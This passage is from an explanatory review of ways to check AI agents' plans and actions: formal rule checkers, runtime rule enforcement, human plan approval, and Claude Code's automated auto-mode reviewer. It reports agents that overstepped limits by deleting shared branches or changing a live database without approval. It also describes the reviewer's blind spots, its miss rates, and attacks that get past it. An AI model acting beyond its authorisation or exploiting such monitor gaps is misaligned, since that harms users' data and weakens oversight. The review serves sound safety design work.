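or, in symbols, ¬delete_old U copy_verified. The operator U, "until", has an exact meaning. For any two statements p and q, "p until q" holds for a plan if there is some step k such that

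- q is true at step k, and
- p is true at every step before k.

Here "delete_old" is true at a step that deletes the old server, and "copy_verified" is true from the step where a comparison succeeds. The checker goes through the plan in order. If "copy_verified" is true at a step, the plan satisfies the rule and the check ends. If "copy_verified" is false and "delete_old" is true, the plan breaks the rule. If both are false, the checker moves on to the next step.

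| Step in the flawed plan | delete_old | copy_verified | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Back up | false | false | Keep going |
| 2. Back up with "--shrink" | false | false | Keep going |
| 3. Delete old server | true | false | Rule broken |

The checker stops at step 3, which destroys the data, because no later step can repair the violation. It therefore reports the fault there rather than at step 4, where the copy fails. In the corrected order (back up, copy across, compare, delete), "copy_verified" becomes true at the third step while "delete_old" is still false, so the plan passes.

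Like the written rule, the formula doesn't catch the invented option. It is also slightly too strict. A plan that makes a backup and then stops would fail, even though it deletes nothing, because "until" requires the verification to happen at some point. A second operator, "weak until", drops this requirement and is probably closer to what the database expert meant. Most database experts have never heard of either operator, so they need help to write the formula.

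### VeriPlan and its sliders

VeriPlan, Lee and colleagues' system for everyday planning, has a language model do the translation and asks the user to confirm it. In one of their scenarios, a counsellor must take three family members from a waiting room to a counselling room, one at a time, without leaving certain pairs alone together.

The user describes the task in ordinary words, and GPT-4 drafts a plan. Meanwhile, the rule translator looks for rules in the same description. It sorts them into six categories, such as fixed times, order, and things that must not happen together, and fills in a temporal logic template for each rule. It then converts the formulas into the input language of a model checker, a program that tests whether a system satisfies a formula by examining every state the system can reach. It also turns each formula back into plain language, and the user ticks the rules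 that are right or asks for a new translation.

Next, the user sets a slider for how strict each rule is. At 100% the rule is hard, and a plan that breaks it fails. At lower settings the rule is soft, so a plan that breaks it can still pass, but VeriPlan notifies the user. VeriPlan checks only a sample of the rules, and it is less likely to pick the softer ones.

A model also translates the plan into the language the checker requires. The checker then lists any broken rules for the user and the planner. The planner gets three attempts in total, after which the user can loosen or rewrite a rule.

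Lee and colleagues tested VeriPlan with 12 people. Each person worked through two of three scenarios using four versions of the system and rated each version on seven-point scales. The table gives the p-value for each comparison with the full system. Wherever the difference was significant, people rated the full system higher.

| Version | Quality of the plans | Usefulness | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
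| Without the sliders | not significant | 0.047 | not significant |
| Without the rule translator | 0.0011 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| Plain language model | 0.0013 | 0.026 | 0.010 |

The translator seems to have mattered more than the sliders. When people couldn't correct the system's reading of their rules, five of the 12 gave up after at most two attempts. One said that wrong rules would mean double-checking every plan anyway. Four people said they couldn't tell what a given slider percentage would do.

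The checker's feedback also gave some people ideas. One participant hadn't thought of taking a family member back to the waiting room, a move that became part of the solution. Another said they might have accepted a wrong answer without the checker if they weren't paying attention. But the study collected ratings and interviews, and didn't count how many flawed plans the checker caught or how many final plans were correct. So although it is decent evidence that people like having a checker, it only weakly supports the claim that the checker protects them from flawed plans.

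### Hard rules and soft preferences

The confusing sliders led to a simpler design in May 2026. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets users write rules freely and mark each as hard or soft. A hard rule, such as "include vegetarian options", goes to the model checker. A soft one, such as "keep a relaxing pace", goes to a second language model that rates the plan from one to five stars. The system shows three candidate plans, starting with the one that breaks the fewest hard rules.

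Twelve everyday users planned a holiday, a wedding or a dinner party. They rated the full system above a language model alone for quality, usefulness and satisfaction, and needed fewer rounds of fixing their rules. When they could use only hard rules, their ratings for usefulness and satisfaction fell. Each check took about three minutes, which discouraged them from experimenting, and they couldn't express a mere preference.

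Mistakes with hard rules upset people far more than mistakes with soft ones. Six of the 12 participants were frustrated because the system misread a hard rule or the checker missed a violation. One called a rule that the checker kept missing "a deal breaker". That reaction seems fair, because the main reason to use a formal checker is that nobody should have to check its work. Participants trusted the star ratings less from the start, and one asked how a plan could get five stars while breaking hard rules.

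### Enforcing a rule while the agent works

A plan checker works from a description of the world in which the comparison in the database plan succeeds. During the run, the comparison might find a corrupt file, or the agent might skip the comparison. An enforced rule can handle both problems because it responds to what actually happens.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, give people a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. The database rule would look like this:

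| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The agent is about to delete a server |
| Condition | No successful comparison has confirmed the copy |
| Response | Stop |

When the model chooses an action, AgentSpec intercepts it before the tool runs. If a rule's trigger matches and its condition is true, the software carries out the rule's response. It can stop the agent, ask a person, make the model reconsider, or run an action the rule's author chose in advance. Under one example rule, the user must confirm any bank transfer to someone outside the family. People can therefore write rules that require approval for some actions and let the rest through. Testing a condition took less than three milliseconds on average, while a coding agent's whole run took about 25 seconds.

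Wang and colleagues first wrote the rules themselves and tested them on a coding agent given 25 kinds of risky instructions. For two kinds, the agent never wrote the intended bug. For the others, it tried to run 364 programs, and the rules flagged 333 (91%). They flagged only 3 of 25 programs with side-channel weaknesses, which leak secrets through clues such as timing. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 to be harmless.

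In simulated homes, the rules stopped every hazardous task in ten categories, including one where the robot had carried out 79% of such tasks when it had no rules. Success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. The rules also kept a self-driving system within the law in all eight traffic scenarios. But the researchers wrote their rules from descriptions of the risks in these same tests, so the results show how well enforcement works when the people writing the rules already know the risks.

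They then asked o1, an older OpenAI model, to write the rules. They gave it three example rules and, for code and robots, a tenth of the risky cases. Its rules stopped 87.3% of the remaining risky code and prevented five of the eight traffic violations. For the robot, the paper reports that the rules stopped 95.6% of risky cases. Elsewhere, though, it gives 95.6% as the precision (the share of stops that were justified) and 71.0% as the recall (the share of risky cases that were stopped), so 71.0% is the safer figure to rely on.

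A person could often have spotted the failure by reading the rule. o1's rule to prevent dangerous spills banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a plant. Some rules for code protected only the files in the examples, and one driving rule made the car stop suddenly for any obstacle within five metres.

### Revising rules as agents change

Enforced rules also go out of date as companies replace models, add tools and change prompts. In *AUTOSPEC*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested expert-written AgentSpec rules on new runs and got much worse results than in the original experiments. In the code test, the rules caught 37 of 38 unsafe runs but also flagged 31 safe ones. In the robot test, they raised no false alarms but caught only 17 of 52 unsafe runs. The robot tasks came from the same collection of household hazards as in the original experiments, but the agent was different and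 the people labelling the runs used their own standard for what was unsafe.

AutoSpec repairs rules like these from examples. People label past runs as safe or unsafe, and the software looks for runs the current rules get wrong. It searches for the few facts that best separate the dangerous runs the rules missed from the safe ones they flagged. It uses those facts to propose edits, such as adding an exception or a new condition, and keeps the edit that improves the score most.

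Suppose a rule flags every program that makes a network call. It wrongly flags nine scripts that only download software packages, so AutoSpec adds an exception for package managers. The rule also misses a script that sends out a password by an unusual route, so AutoSpec adds a second branch that flags any program that reads credentials and contacts an outside computer.

Ma and colleagues measured the rules with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards a high detection rate and few false alarms. AutoSpec's revisions raised the score from 0.70 to 0.98 for code and from 0.49 to 0.93 for robots. In a separate experiment, the revised rules scored 0.96 for code and 0.84 for robots on the 30% of tasks kept back during revision. The revised rules also stay short enough to read. Ten practitioners rated them easier to understand and modify than the decisions of a language model that had learned from the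 same kind of examples.

The method has two weak points. AutoSpec can use only facts that somebody has already programmed it to recognise, and each test had 16 to 24 of these. It also depends on the labels, which it is meant to collect partly from people's everyday approvals and refusals. If people approve dangerous commands without reading them, AutoSpec will learn to allow those commands.

In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) have the agent check after its actions whether something has gone wrong. If it has, the agent repairs what it can, ends the task, and writes a new rule that blocks similar plans in future. This would be too late to prevent the first loss of a database, but it could prevent another.

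AIR detected more than 90% of incidents across coding, household and computer-use agents when it used rules that the researchers wrote. When it used rules that GPT-5 wrote, the rate ranged from 84.6% to 96.0%. AIR raised no false alarms on 50 safe household tasks, but the tasks took about 1.4 times as long. Some of GPT-5's rules were too narrow, covering a metal fork in a microwave but no other dangerous object. Others called for impossible repairs, such as restoring a deleted file. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people need to check and correct such rules.

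AIR also loses part of the advantage of software checks, because its conditions are written in plain language and the agent's own model judges whether they are true. Plain language makes rules much easier to write and lets them cover ideas such as "a sensitive file", but the same misunderstanding by the model can cause both a bad action and the failure to notice it.

### When the formula doesn't match the rule

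A checker can apply a formula correctly and still give the wrong answer, because the formula may not mean what its author intended. In one of the VeriPlan paper's templates, the rule in words is that a robot will keep cleaning until it finishes or its battery runs out. But the formula beside it has the robot clean until it finishes or its battery is *not* dead, so a robot with a charged battery satisfies it without cleaning anything.

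Lee and colleagues compared U-Define's translations of 36 rules from their user study with versions that a researcher wrote. The text of the formulas was 83% similar on average, but this measures matching characters, not the share of rules that were translated correctly. Most differences were in names. For example, the translator wrote "mom_external_battery_charger" where the researcher wrote "mom_takes_battery_charger", and a program may treat these as two unrelated facts.

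Other errors changed a rule's meaning. "At least one snack must be given to the cook during the cooking process" became a formula that only required a snack at some point. The plan can also be mistranslated. In one case, a step for dicing tomatoes and basil became a mixing step, so the checker tested a slightly different plan from the one on the user's screen.

Turning each formula back into plain language gives the user a chance to notice such errors, but a model that translates in both directions might repeat its own misunderstanding. In *An LLM-powered Collaborative Task Planning Framework*, Favier, La and colleagues (2025) therefore use a different model to translate the formulas back. Their system first breaks a request into smaller, more explicit constraints and explains its choices, so the user can object early. It then encodes the constraints in PDDL3, a formal language for planning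 problems, and a program checks the syntax.

In this system, a conventional planner writes the plan from the constraints, and the user watches a simulation of the result. That removes the risk that a language model will invent a step, but a mistranslated constraint will still produce the wrong plan. Extra constraints can also make a problem harder or impossible to solve. Favier and colleagues demonstrate the system but don't report how often the translations are right.

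Even a faithful translation doesn't help if the rule is wrong. If an engineer defines "copy_verified" to mean only that a file with the right name exists, the checker would approve an empty file every time, while a human reviewer might question it.

### Rules that nobody encoded

Railways have used formal checks for years, and one railway paper explains unusually clearly what a checker leaves out. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) covers data for the European train control system, such as speed limits and the positions of the beacons that send information to passing trains. Bad data can be dangerous. In 2019 a French high-speed train running under this system went through a set of points at 165 km/h where the limit was 100 km/h, and investigators later recommended using formal proof tools when evaluating how such data is checked.

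In their pipeline, the language model Claude drafts rules and the programs that read the data. A solver, a program that tests logical statements, then checks the track data against the rules. One rule requires beacons in the same group to be at least five metres apart. An engineer reviews every rule Claude drafts and every violation the solver finds before anyone acts on it.

The researchers collected 147 rules from the official specifications. Only 43 can be checked from the track data they have. Checking the others would require, for example, a simulation of the equipment on board or knowledge of operating procedures. So far the researchers have encoded 22 of the 43, along with 60 rules of their own about engineering practice and data consistency. A clean result from this checker therefore covers about 15% of the official rules (22 of 147).

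Lecomte and Germain tested 42 of their rules on data with deliberate errors. Twenty-eight found no violation, and seven found violations that matched the planted errors. The other seven had nothing to check, for instance because the track had no loops. The solver reports these separately so that people don't mistake them for passes, a sensible practice that other checkers could copy. The researchers warn that a rule nobody has encoded can't catch anything and that a wrong rule will let errors through, so people remain responsible for reviewing the rules.

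Signalling engineers start with a written specification, but the six professionals who tried U-Define, including a construction superintendent with 32 years of experience, had to produce their rules from memory. They followed many of these rules on "autopilot" and struggled to list them all. They also assumed the system shared their background knowledge, but the system interpreted "one year" as twelve months when a university employee meant a nine-month academic year. In response, four of the six simplified their tasks and rules.

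Many of the rules the professionals did remember didn't fit the system's logic. Linear temporal logic handles "paint the walls before installing the toilet" well, but it isn't designed for arithmetic or durations, so a budget of $3,500 or a permit that takes a month needs another kind of check. Checks failed more often for the professionals than for the everyday users, and the professionals rated the system's performance lower. Better software could solve the arithmetic problem fairly easily. Getting experts to remember every rule they follow is harder, and this is a problem for written instructions as well as for checkers.

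### Rules that allow almost anything

People can also write rules that are too broad to protect them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users list commands that it may run without asking. A user might allow only the command that runs a project's tests, or any command that starts with "python". The second rule allows nearly everything, since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

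Anthropic's August 2026 announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that, by June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule allowing shell commands. It adds that 5% allow any command outright and another 43% have rules for Python or similar tools that are "essentially equivalent in practice". It is unclear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule, so the proportion of active users whose rules allowed almost any command could be about 48% or about 24%. Anthropic published the figures while arguing for its own automated reviewer, but they come from users' settings and are hard to dismiss.

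These rules worked exactly as written. The people who wrote them probably wanted fewer interruptions, and one broad rule takes less effort than dozens of narrow ones. A rule that broad stops very little, even when it is enforced. An organisation could have specialists write the rules and prevent everyone else from loosening them, as the railway engineers do with their reviews, but most people who use coding agents have no such specialist. Anthropic's automatic mode now ignores the broadest permissions and sends the commands they would have allowed to an AI reviewer.

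## The case for a person approving the plan before it runs

The professionals who tested U-Define couldn't list every rule they work by, and a checker can apply only the rules it is given. But a person may still recognise a plan that breaks a rule they couldn't list in advance. Supporters of plan review therefore want a person to read the plan before the agent acts on it, at least when a mistake would be serious.

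Suppose the steps of the database plan are now in the right order: back up, copy across, compare, delete the old server. The plan passes every formal check, but the reviewer happens to know that the payroll program will keep reading from the old server until Friday. No rule covers this because nobody had planned to delete that server before. The reviewer adds "wait until Monday" to the last step so that the deletion doesn't disrupt payroll.

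Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) make much the same argument in *Magentic-UI*, which describes an experimental Microsoft agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. The agent shows the user a plan before it starts. In one example, a user asks for a charger for a Surface laptop. An agent might reasonably plan to search Amazon, but a user who knows that only Microsoft's own site sells the official charger can change that step. Mozannar and colleagues also expect plan review to reveal misunderstandings early, which wastes less time than discovering them after an agent has worked for an hour.

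Plans are also often short. On three of the four sets of tasks that Mozannar and colleagues used, the median plan had two steps and the longest had nine, though a plan for a large change to a program would probably be longer. When a task needs dozens of separate approvals, users sometimes stop paying attention to them, according to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026). Approving a plan instead moves their attention "from the individual step to the overall strategy", where, in Anthropic's experience, people most want a say.

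### From request to approved plan

In its full form, plan review has six stages:

1. The agent investigates without changing anything. For the database move, it might list the files on the old server and read the backup tool's help text.
2. It asks about anything it can't find out, such as whether another program still uses the old server.
3. It writes a plan and shows it to the person.
4. The person edits the plan, sends it back with comments, or approves it. If the planner revises the plan, the person reads the new version.
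5. The software fixes the approved version, and the agent starts work.
6. If the agent needs to depart from the plan, it stops and asks for approval of a new one.

Several coding agents now have a "plan mode" that covers the early stages. *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026) says that Google's agent can read a project and look up a database's structure, but can't modify any files except its own plans. It can also stop to ask the user a question instead of guessing. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* describes a similar mode that allows database queries that only read data. An agent that investigates this way could discover that the backup tool has no "--shrink" option before a person sees the plan.

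Other plan modes restrict the agent less. xAI's *Plan Mode* warns that its coding agent, Grok Build, loses only its editing tools while it plans. Shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer, follow the session's usual permissions and can still write to files. If the user has set the session to approve everything, the agent could change things before anyone has seen a plan.

The designs differ most in what follows approval:

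| Design | While the agent plans | What the person can do | After approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | It reads files and outside data | Answer questions and refine the plan | The session moves to a mode that allows edits |
| Grok Build | It can't use its editing tools | Comment on lines, request changes, approve or quit | The earlier permission settings return |
| Claude Code | It explores, normally without editing | Rewrite the plan, approve it or ask for more planning | The agent works in automatic mode or asks about each edit |
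| Magentic-UI | It can search the web and reuse saved plans | Edit steps, request a new plan or accept | The agent needs approval for a new plan |

According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, approving a plan in Claude Code ends plan mode and switches the session to a general permission setting. If the work later changes direction, the user has to turn plan mode on again to get another plan. Magentic-UI comes closer to the sixth stage. Its lead agent reviews progress after each round of work. If it decides the plan no longer fits, it drafts another and waits for the user to accept it. But the same agent decides whether a new plan is necessary, so it could drift from the approved plan without asking the user.

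Some assistants treat silence as approval. *Combining LLM, Non-monotonic Logical Reasoning, and Human-in-the-loop Feedback*, by Fu, Jauw and Sridharan, describes a household agent that shows the person the current task and the one it expects next, pauses briefly, and goes ahead if nobody objects. That seems fine for fetching a newspaper, which the agent can put back. It seems inadequate for deleting a server, because the reviewer might be silent only because they are away.

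### Plan, validate, execute

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* recommends a strict version of plan approval, which it calls Plan-Validate-Execute, for fields such as medicine, finance and industrial control. An expert reads the whole plan and judges whether it is logical, safe and suited to the goal. The executor can't begin until the expert approves it.

The guide's sample code also partly enforces the approved plan by giving the executor, at each step, only the tool named for that step. In the database plan, the agent wouldn't have the deletion tool during the comparison. It could still use the right tool on the wrong server, so the arguments need a separate check.

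Locking the plan before it runs also improves security. Attackers sometimes hide instructions in web pages or emails, hoping an agent will obey them, a technique called prompt injection. If the plan is already locked when the agent reads the hidden text, the text can't add a step, though it can still corrupt information that later steps use. The protection is weaker if the agent reads the text while still planning, as many plan modes allow.

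The guide expresses less confidence in people than the pattern's name suggests. It argues that an expert should judge the plan first, because planners can be "convincingly wrong" and even perfect supervision of each step can't fix a bad plan. But it also cites He and colleagues (2025), who found that convincing plans often mislead people who help with planning, and that these people do better when they supervise concrete actions. The guide therefore recommends automatic planning with human supervision during the work for many critical systems, and adds expert approval of the plan where the risk is highest. This is a reasonable compromise, but it depends on experts resisting a persuasive plan better than other people do.

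### What help from a user added in Magentic-UI

Mozannar and colleagues tried to measure what a helpful user contributes. They ran Magentic-UI on 162 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that can require web searches, files and code. Language models simulated the users, commenting on the plan and answering when the agent asked for help. The agent ran on GPT-4o, now an old model.

| Help available | Tasks completed |
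|---|---|
| None | 30.3% |
| A simulated user with a stronger model, o4-mini | 42.6% |
| A simulated user with GPT-4o and notes on each task | 51.9% |

The notes, which included a plan a person had written for the task, helped more than a stronger model did. This fits the view of supporters of plan review, who expect the reviewer's main advantage to be knowledge the agent lacks.

It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from plan review, though. The simulated user with notes also helped during the work in 10% of tasks. In 18% of tasks it supplied the final answer because Magentic-UI hadn't produced one, which could account for much of the 21.6-point improvement. It also sometimes revealed the answer by accident. Mozannar and colleagues regard the results as a lower bound, since a real person can step in at any moment. But a real person, unlike the simulated users, can also get bored or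 skim the plan.

They also watched 12 real people use the system for an hour each, on jobs such as ordering a pizza and working out whether an aquarium pass would save money. Seven participants edited plans to add their own preferences, and one found this easier than writing a plan from scratch. Another said they were "quite lenient on the plans" because they were new to the system and didn't yet know what it could do. The researchers didn't plant flaws in the plans or count how many flaws participants caught.

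### Why people reject 39% of plans

The largest body of evidence on plan review comes from Claude Code. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of its individual permission requests.

The gap suggests that people engage more closely with plans than with single requests. A plan is often the first sign of how the agent understood the task, and it comes when mistakes are still easy to correct. A request to run one command comes in the middle of something else, and approving it is the quickest way to continue.

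A rejection doesn't necessarily mean that the user found a flaw, though, and Anthropic doesn't break the figure down by reason. The option for refusing a plan in Claude Code reads "No, keep planning", so someone who likes the plan but wants a different folder name may choose it. If Claude Code's users resemble the participants in the Magentic-UI study, many of their rejections are about preferences. One task could also produce several rejections as the user refines the plan, and people may choose plan mode mainly for difficult or unclear tasks.

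The 39% rejection rate also doesn't measure whether people reject the right plans. Ana, Ben and Cleo approved the same share of plans with very different accuracy, and similarly, either a careful reviewer or someone choosing at random could reject 39% of plans.

The 3% figure is just as ambiguous on its own. Anthropic acknowledges that most permission requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so even a perfect reviewer might refuse very few. Determining how accurate reviewers are requires controlled studies.

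### What a reviewer needs to see

A reviewer can't judge a step that reads "optimise the backup". The plan should at least name the tool and its arguments, because a reviewer can spot an option the planner made up only by seeing the exact command. This conflicts slightly with making plans easy to read. Mozannar and colleagues chose plain-language steps for Magentic-UI because users would struggle with a plan written as a Python program. Each step could have a plain sentence with the command below it.

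The plan should also state the agent's assumptions so that reviewers, who may know more than the agent about their own circumstances, can correct them. When one participant in the Magentic-UI study asked about aquarium prices, the agent assumed the participant didn't live in Washington state. A line in the plan such as "assumes you live outside Washington" would have let the participant correct this in seconds.

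A plan should clearly mark the steps that nobody can reverse. In Magentic-UI, developers label each type of action as always irreversible (uploading a file), maybe irreversible (clicking a button) or never irreversible (scrolling). The system uses these labels to decide when to ask for approval during the work, but they would be just as useful in a plan. Developers, not the planner, should probably assign them, since a planner that deletes a server too early may also be wrong about what it can restore.

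Finally, factual claims need evidence. If a step relies on an option of the backup tool, the reviewer should be able to open the part of the help text that describes it. The software, rather than the planner, should attach that text, because the planner could make up both the option and its source.

With these additions, the original flawed database plan looks like this:

| Step | Tool and arguments | Assumption | Reversible? | Evidence |
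|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Save a backup | Backup tool; save to old server | The old server has enough space | Yes | Reading of free space |
| 2. Make the backup smaller | Backup tool; "--shrink" | The tool accepts this option | Yes | None; the help text doesn't list it |
| 3. Delete the old server | Server tool; delete old server | Nobody needs anything on it | **No** | None |
| 4. Copy the backup across | Copy tool; from old server to new | The old server still exists | Yes | None; step 3 deletes it |

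A reviewer in a hurry could start with the one irreversible step, see that nothing supports its assumption, and then notice that step 4 needs the server that step 3 deletes. The table still doesn't show that the plan lacks a comparison. A line for how someone will check that the work succeeded would expose the gap, because it would be blank in the database plan. A design specification by Grida, a software maker, requires every plan to include this line, along with the intended result and the important decisions.

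All this detail makes the plan longer, which undermines one of the main arguments for reviewing plans. Five of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI already complained that its plans were wordy or that single steps contained several ideas. A sensible compromise might be to show irreversible or unsupported steps in full and let the reviewer expand the others.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

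The European Union's AI Act doesn't mention plan review, but it does require human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems for remote biometric identification and for screening job applicants. An agent that moves an ordinary company's database probably isn't one of them. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the company that supplies a high-risk system must make it possible, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, for the people overseeing it to:

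- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Approving a plan beforehand would help a person override a system's output, but it wouldn't be enough alone, because the article also covers oversight while the system is in use. The words "safe state" matter for planners too, because if someone stopped the agent between steps 3 and 4 of the flawed database plan, the old server would be gone and the data would be on neither machine.

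Article 14's requirement on automation bias is fairly weak. Overseers must be able to remain aware of the bias, but a person can know about it and still approve a bad plan. The article doesn't set a minimum detection rate or require anyone to measure one. It is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control.

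Article 14 doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, partly because the technical standards companies need to comply were late. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as job screening, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

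### What plan review costs

Supporters accept that plan review is slow. The agent can't act until it has written the whole plan and a reviewer has approved it. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* estimates that planning a complex task can take 3,000 to 4,500 tokens, which may be more than a step-by-step agent uses for an entire simple job. If an early step fails, much of that planning may be wasted.

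Requiring approval for every departure from the plan adds to the delay. In a set of game-like web tasks, Magentic-UI made a new plan 52.9% of the time, and each of those plans would have needed another approval if a person had been in charge. Three participants in the user study found it excessive to approve a new plan when they had requested the change themselves. Including alternatives in the original plan can reduce these interruptions, and the guide recommends this for critical or lengthy tasks. The database plan could contain the line "if the comparison fails, keep the old server and copy again", and the reviewer could approve both branches at once.

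Whether review is worth the time it still takes depends mostly on how much damage a bad plan could do. Suppose one plan in 100 is flawed, the reviewer catches half of the flawed ones, and each review takes five minutes. The reviewer then stops one bad plan per 200 reviews, which take about 17 hours. That much time is worth spending to avoid losing a database, but not to avoid a badly named file.

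Companies that make coding agents make similar distinctions. According to a newer edition of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, by December 2026 the latest versions of Claude Code started interactive sessions in automatic mode, so users who want to review a plan generally have to opt in. Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. xAI suggests plan mode for unclear requirements and major restructuring, and tells users to skip it for renaming, formatting and obvious bug fixes.

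## The case for automated reviewers that call a person when in doubt

A person who reads every plan from a good planner spends most of the time confirming that nothing is wrong. Some developers would give this work to an automated reviewer, an AI model that judges another model's plans or actions. People would then see only the cases where the reviewer is unsure or where a mistake would be serious.

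Like a formal plan checker, an automated reviewer can check thousands of actions without getting tired, but it doesn't need anyone to turn rules into formulas first. It can therefore apply an instruction such as "don't touch anything the finance team uses". However, it is also a language model, and it may misread that instruction the same way the planner did.

### How auto mode reviews an action

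The best-documented automated reviewer is the one behind auto mode in Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes the incidents that led to it. One agent deleted branches of a shared project after misreading an instruction, and another tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic calls such agents overeager because they try to help but do more than the user would approve.

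When the agent chooses an action, Claude Code works through these steps:

1. If the action matches a permission rule, that rule usually decides whether it runs.
2. Most file reads, and most edits inside the project folder, run without review.
3. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the reviewer. A quick first pass answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, a second pass reasons in writing and makes the final decision.
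4. If the reviewer blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue.

The reviewer works from deliberately limited information:

| In the reviewer's input | Left out |
|---|---|
| The user's messages | The agent's explanations of what it is doing |
| The agent's commands and other tool calls, except read-only lookups | The results of those calls |
| The project's CLAUDE.md file | The text of web pages and other files the agent has read |

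Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It leaves out the results because a web page or file may contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic tried including both, the reviewer did worse on a test of overeager actions.

The drawback is that the reviewer sometimes can't recognise a hallucinated step. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it. In the database plan, the reviewer would see the command that compares the copy with the original, but not whether the comparison succeeded. Developers can partly fix this by writing a small program that attaches a note to a result. The reviewer does receive these notes, according to Anthropic's documentation.

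The reviewer mostly judges whether the user authorised an action. By default, it blocks changes to live databases, mass deletion of cloud storage, and the deletion of data stores or similar resources that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name. But a user who asks an agent to move a database and then delete "old-server-2" has named the server, so the reviewer could allow the deletion even if it comes before the database is copied.

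### Written rules and the route back to a person

Users can adjust the reviewer in ordinary language. A line such as "never force push" in CLAUDE.md reaches both the agent and the reviewer, so the same sentence works as rule injection and as a standard for review. Users can also list the servers and websites they trust. The settings that Anthropic describes for the reviewer's own rules have an order of priority:

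| Rule or request | Effect | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard deny | Always blocks | Never send customer records outside the company |
| Soft deny | Blocks unless an exception or a specific request applies | Don't delete servers |
| Allow | Makes an exception to a soft deny | Deleting test servers is fine |
| Specific request from the user | Overrides any remaining soft deny | "Delete old-server-2" |

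A vague request doesn't count as permission. "Clean up the repo" wouldn't authorise overwriting the project's shared history, for example.

These rules are easy to weaken by accident. A new list of soft denies replaces the built-in ones, so someone who forgets to include the defaults loses them all. An individual developer's exception can also override a soft deny that the company wrote. A company that wants a limit nobody can loosen needs a separate deny rule, which software enforces before the reviewer is involved.

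Users can also state a limit in conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying". The reviewer then blocks deployments until the user lifts the limit, even if the agent decides the condition has been met. However, Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, which can remove the limit.

A person gets control back in two main ways. An ask rule makes Claude Code stop for approval whenever a certain kind of action comes up. Auto mode also pauses after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, and Claude Code asks the user about the blocked action. If the user approves it, auto mode resumes. If nobody is available to answer, the action doesn't run and the agent continues with other work.

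Auto mode only loosely follows the principle of calling a person when in doubt, because the reviewer doesn't alert anyone when it narrowly decides to allow an action. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working rather than ask clarifying questions that could expose a misunderstanding earlier.

### How often the reviewer is wrong

Before the launch, Anthropic tested the reviewer on three sets of actions:

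| Test | Measure | First pass | Both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The complete reviewer caught about 83% of real overeager actions and wrongly rejected 0.4% of acceptable actions. Its second pass removed nearly all the false alarms but also let more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is a rough figure because it comes from only 52 examples, and Anthropic has since moved the reviewer to a newer model.

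Claude Code could treat disagreement between the two passes as a sign of doubt and send those cases to a person. Judging by these figures, that would catch about 60% of the overeager actions that now get through, but it would also interrupt people over roughly 8% of harmless actions. At hundreds of actions a day, that would bring back much of the clicking that auto mode is meant to remove.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. In one case, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

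People can also deliberately get around such reviewers. In artificial attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, the miss rate was still 7% after improvements, down from 12%.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, objected to this approach when auto mode launched. He doesn't trust an AI model to guard against hidden instructions, because its decisions can vary. He would rather run agents in a sandbox, a closed environment where fixed rules limit which files and network connections they can use. But sandboxes and automated reviewers can work together. A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do, but it doesn't help choose between two actions that the agent needs permission to take.

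### Harm in real sessions

In August 2026, Anthropic reported on how auto mode had performed in real use. The analysis covered sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how much harm the agent did and how clearly the user had asked for it. Harm that scored at least 7 on a ten-point scale, such as deleting rows from a live database, counted as serious.

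Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. Anthropic found this gap at every severity level it tested.

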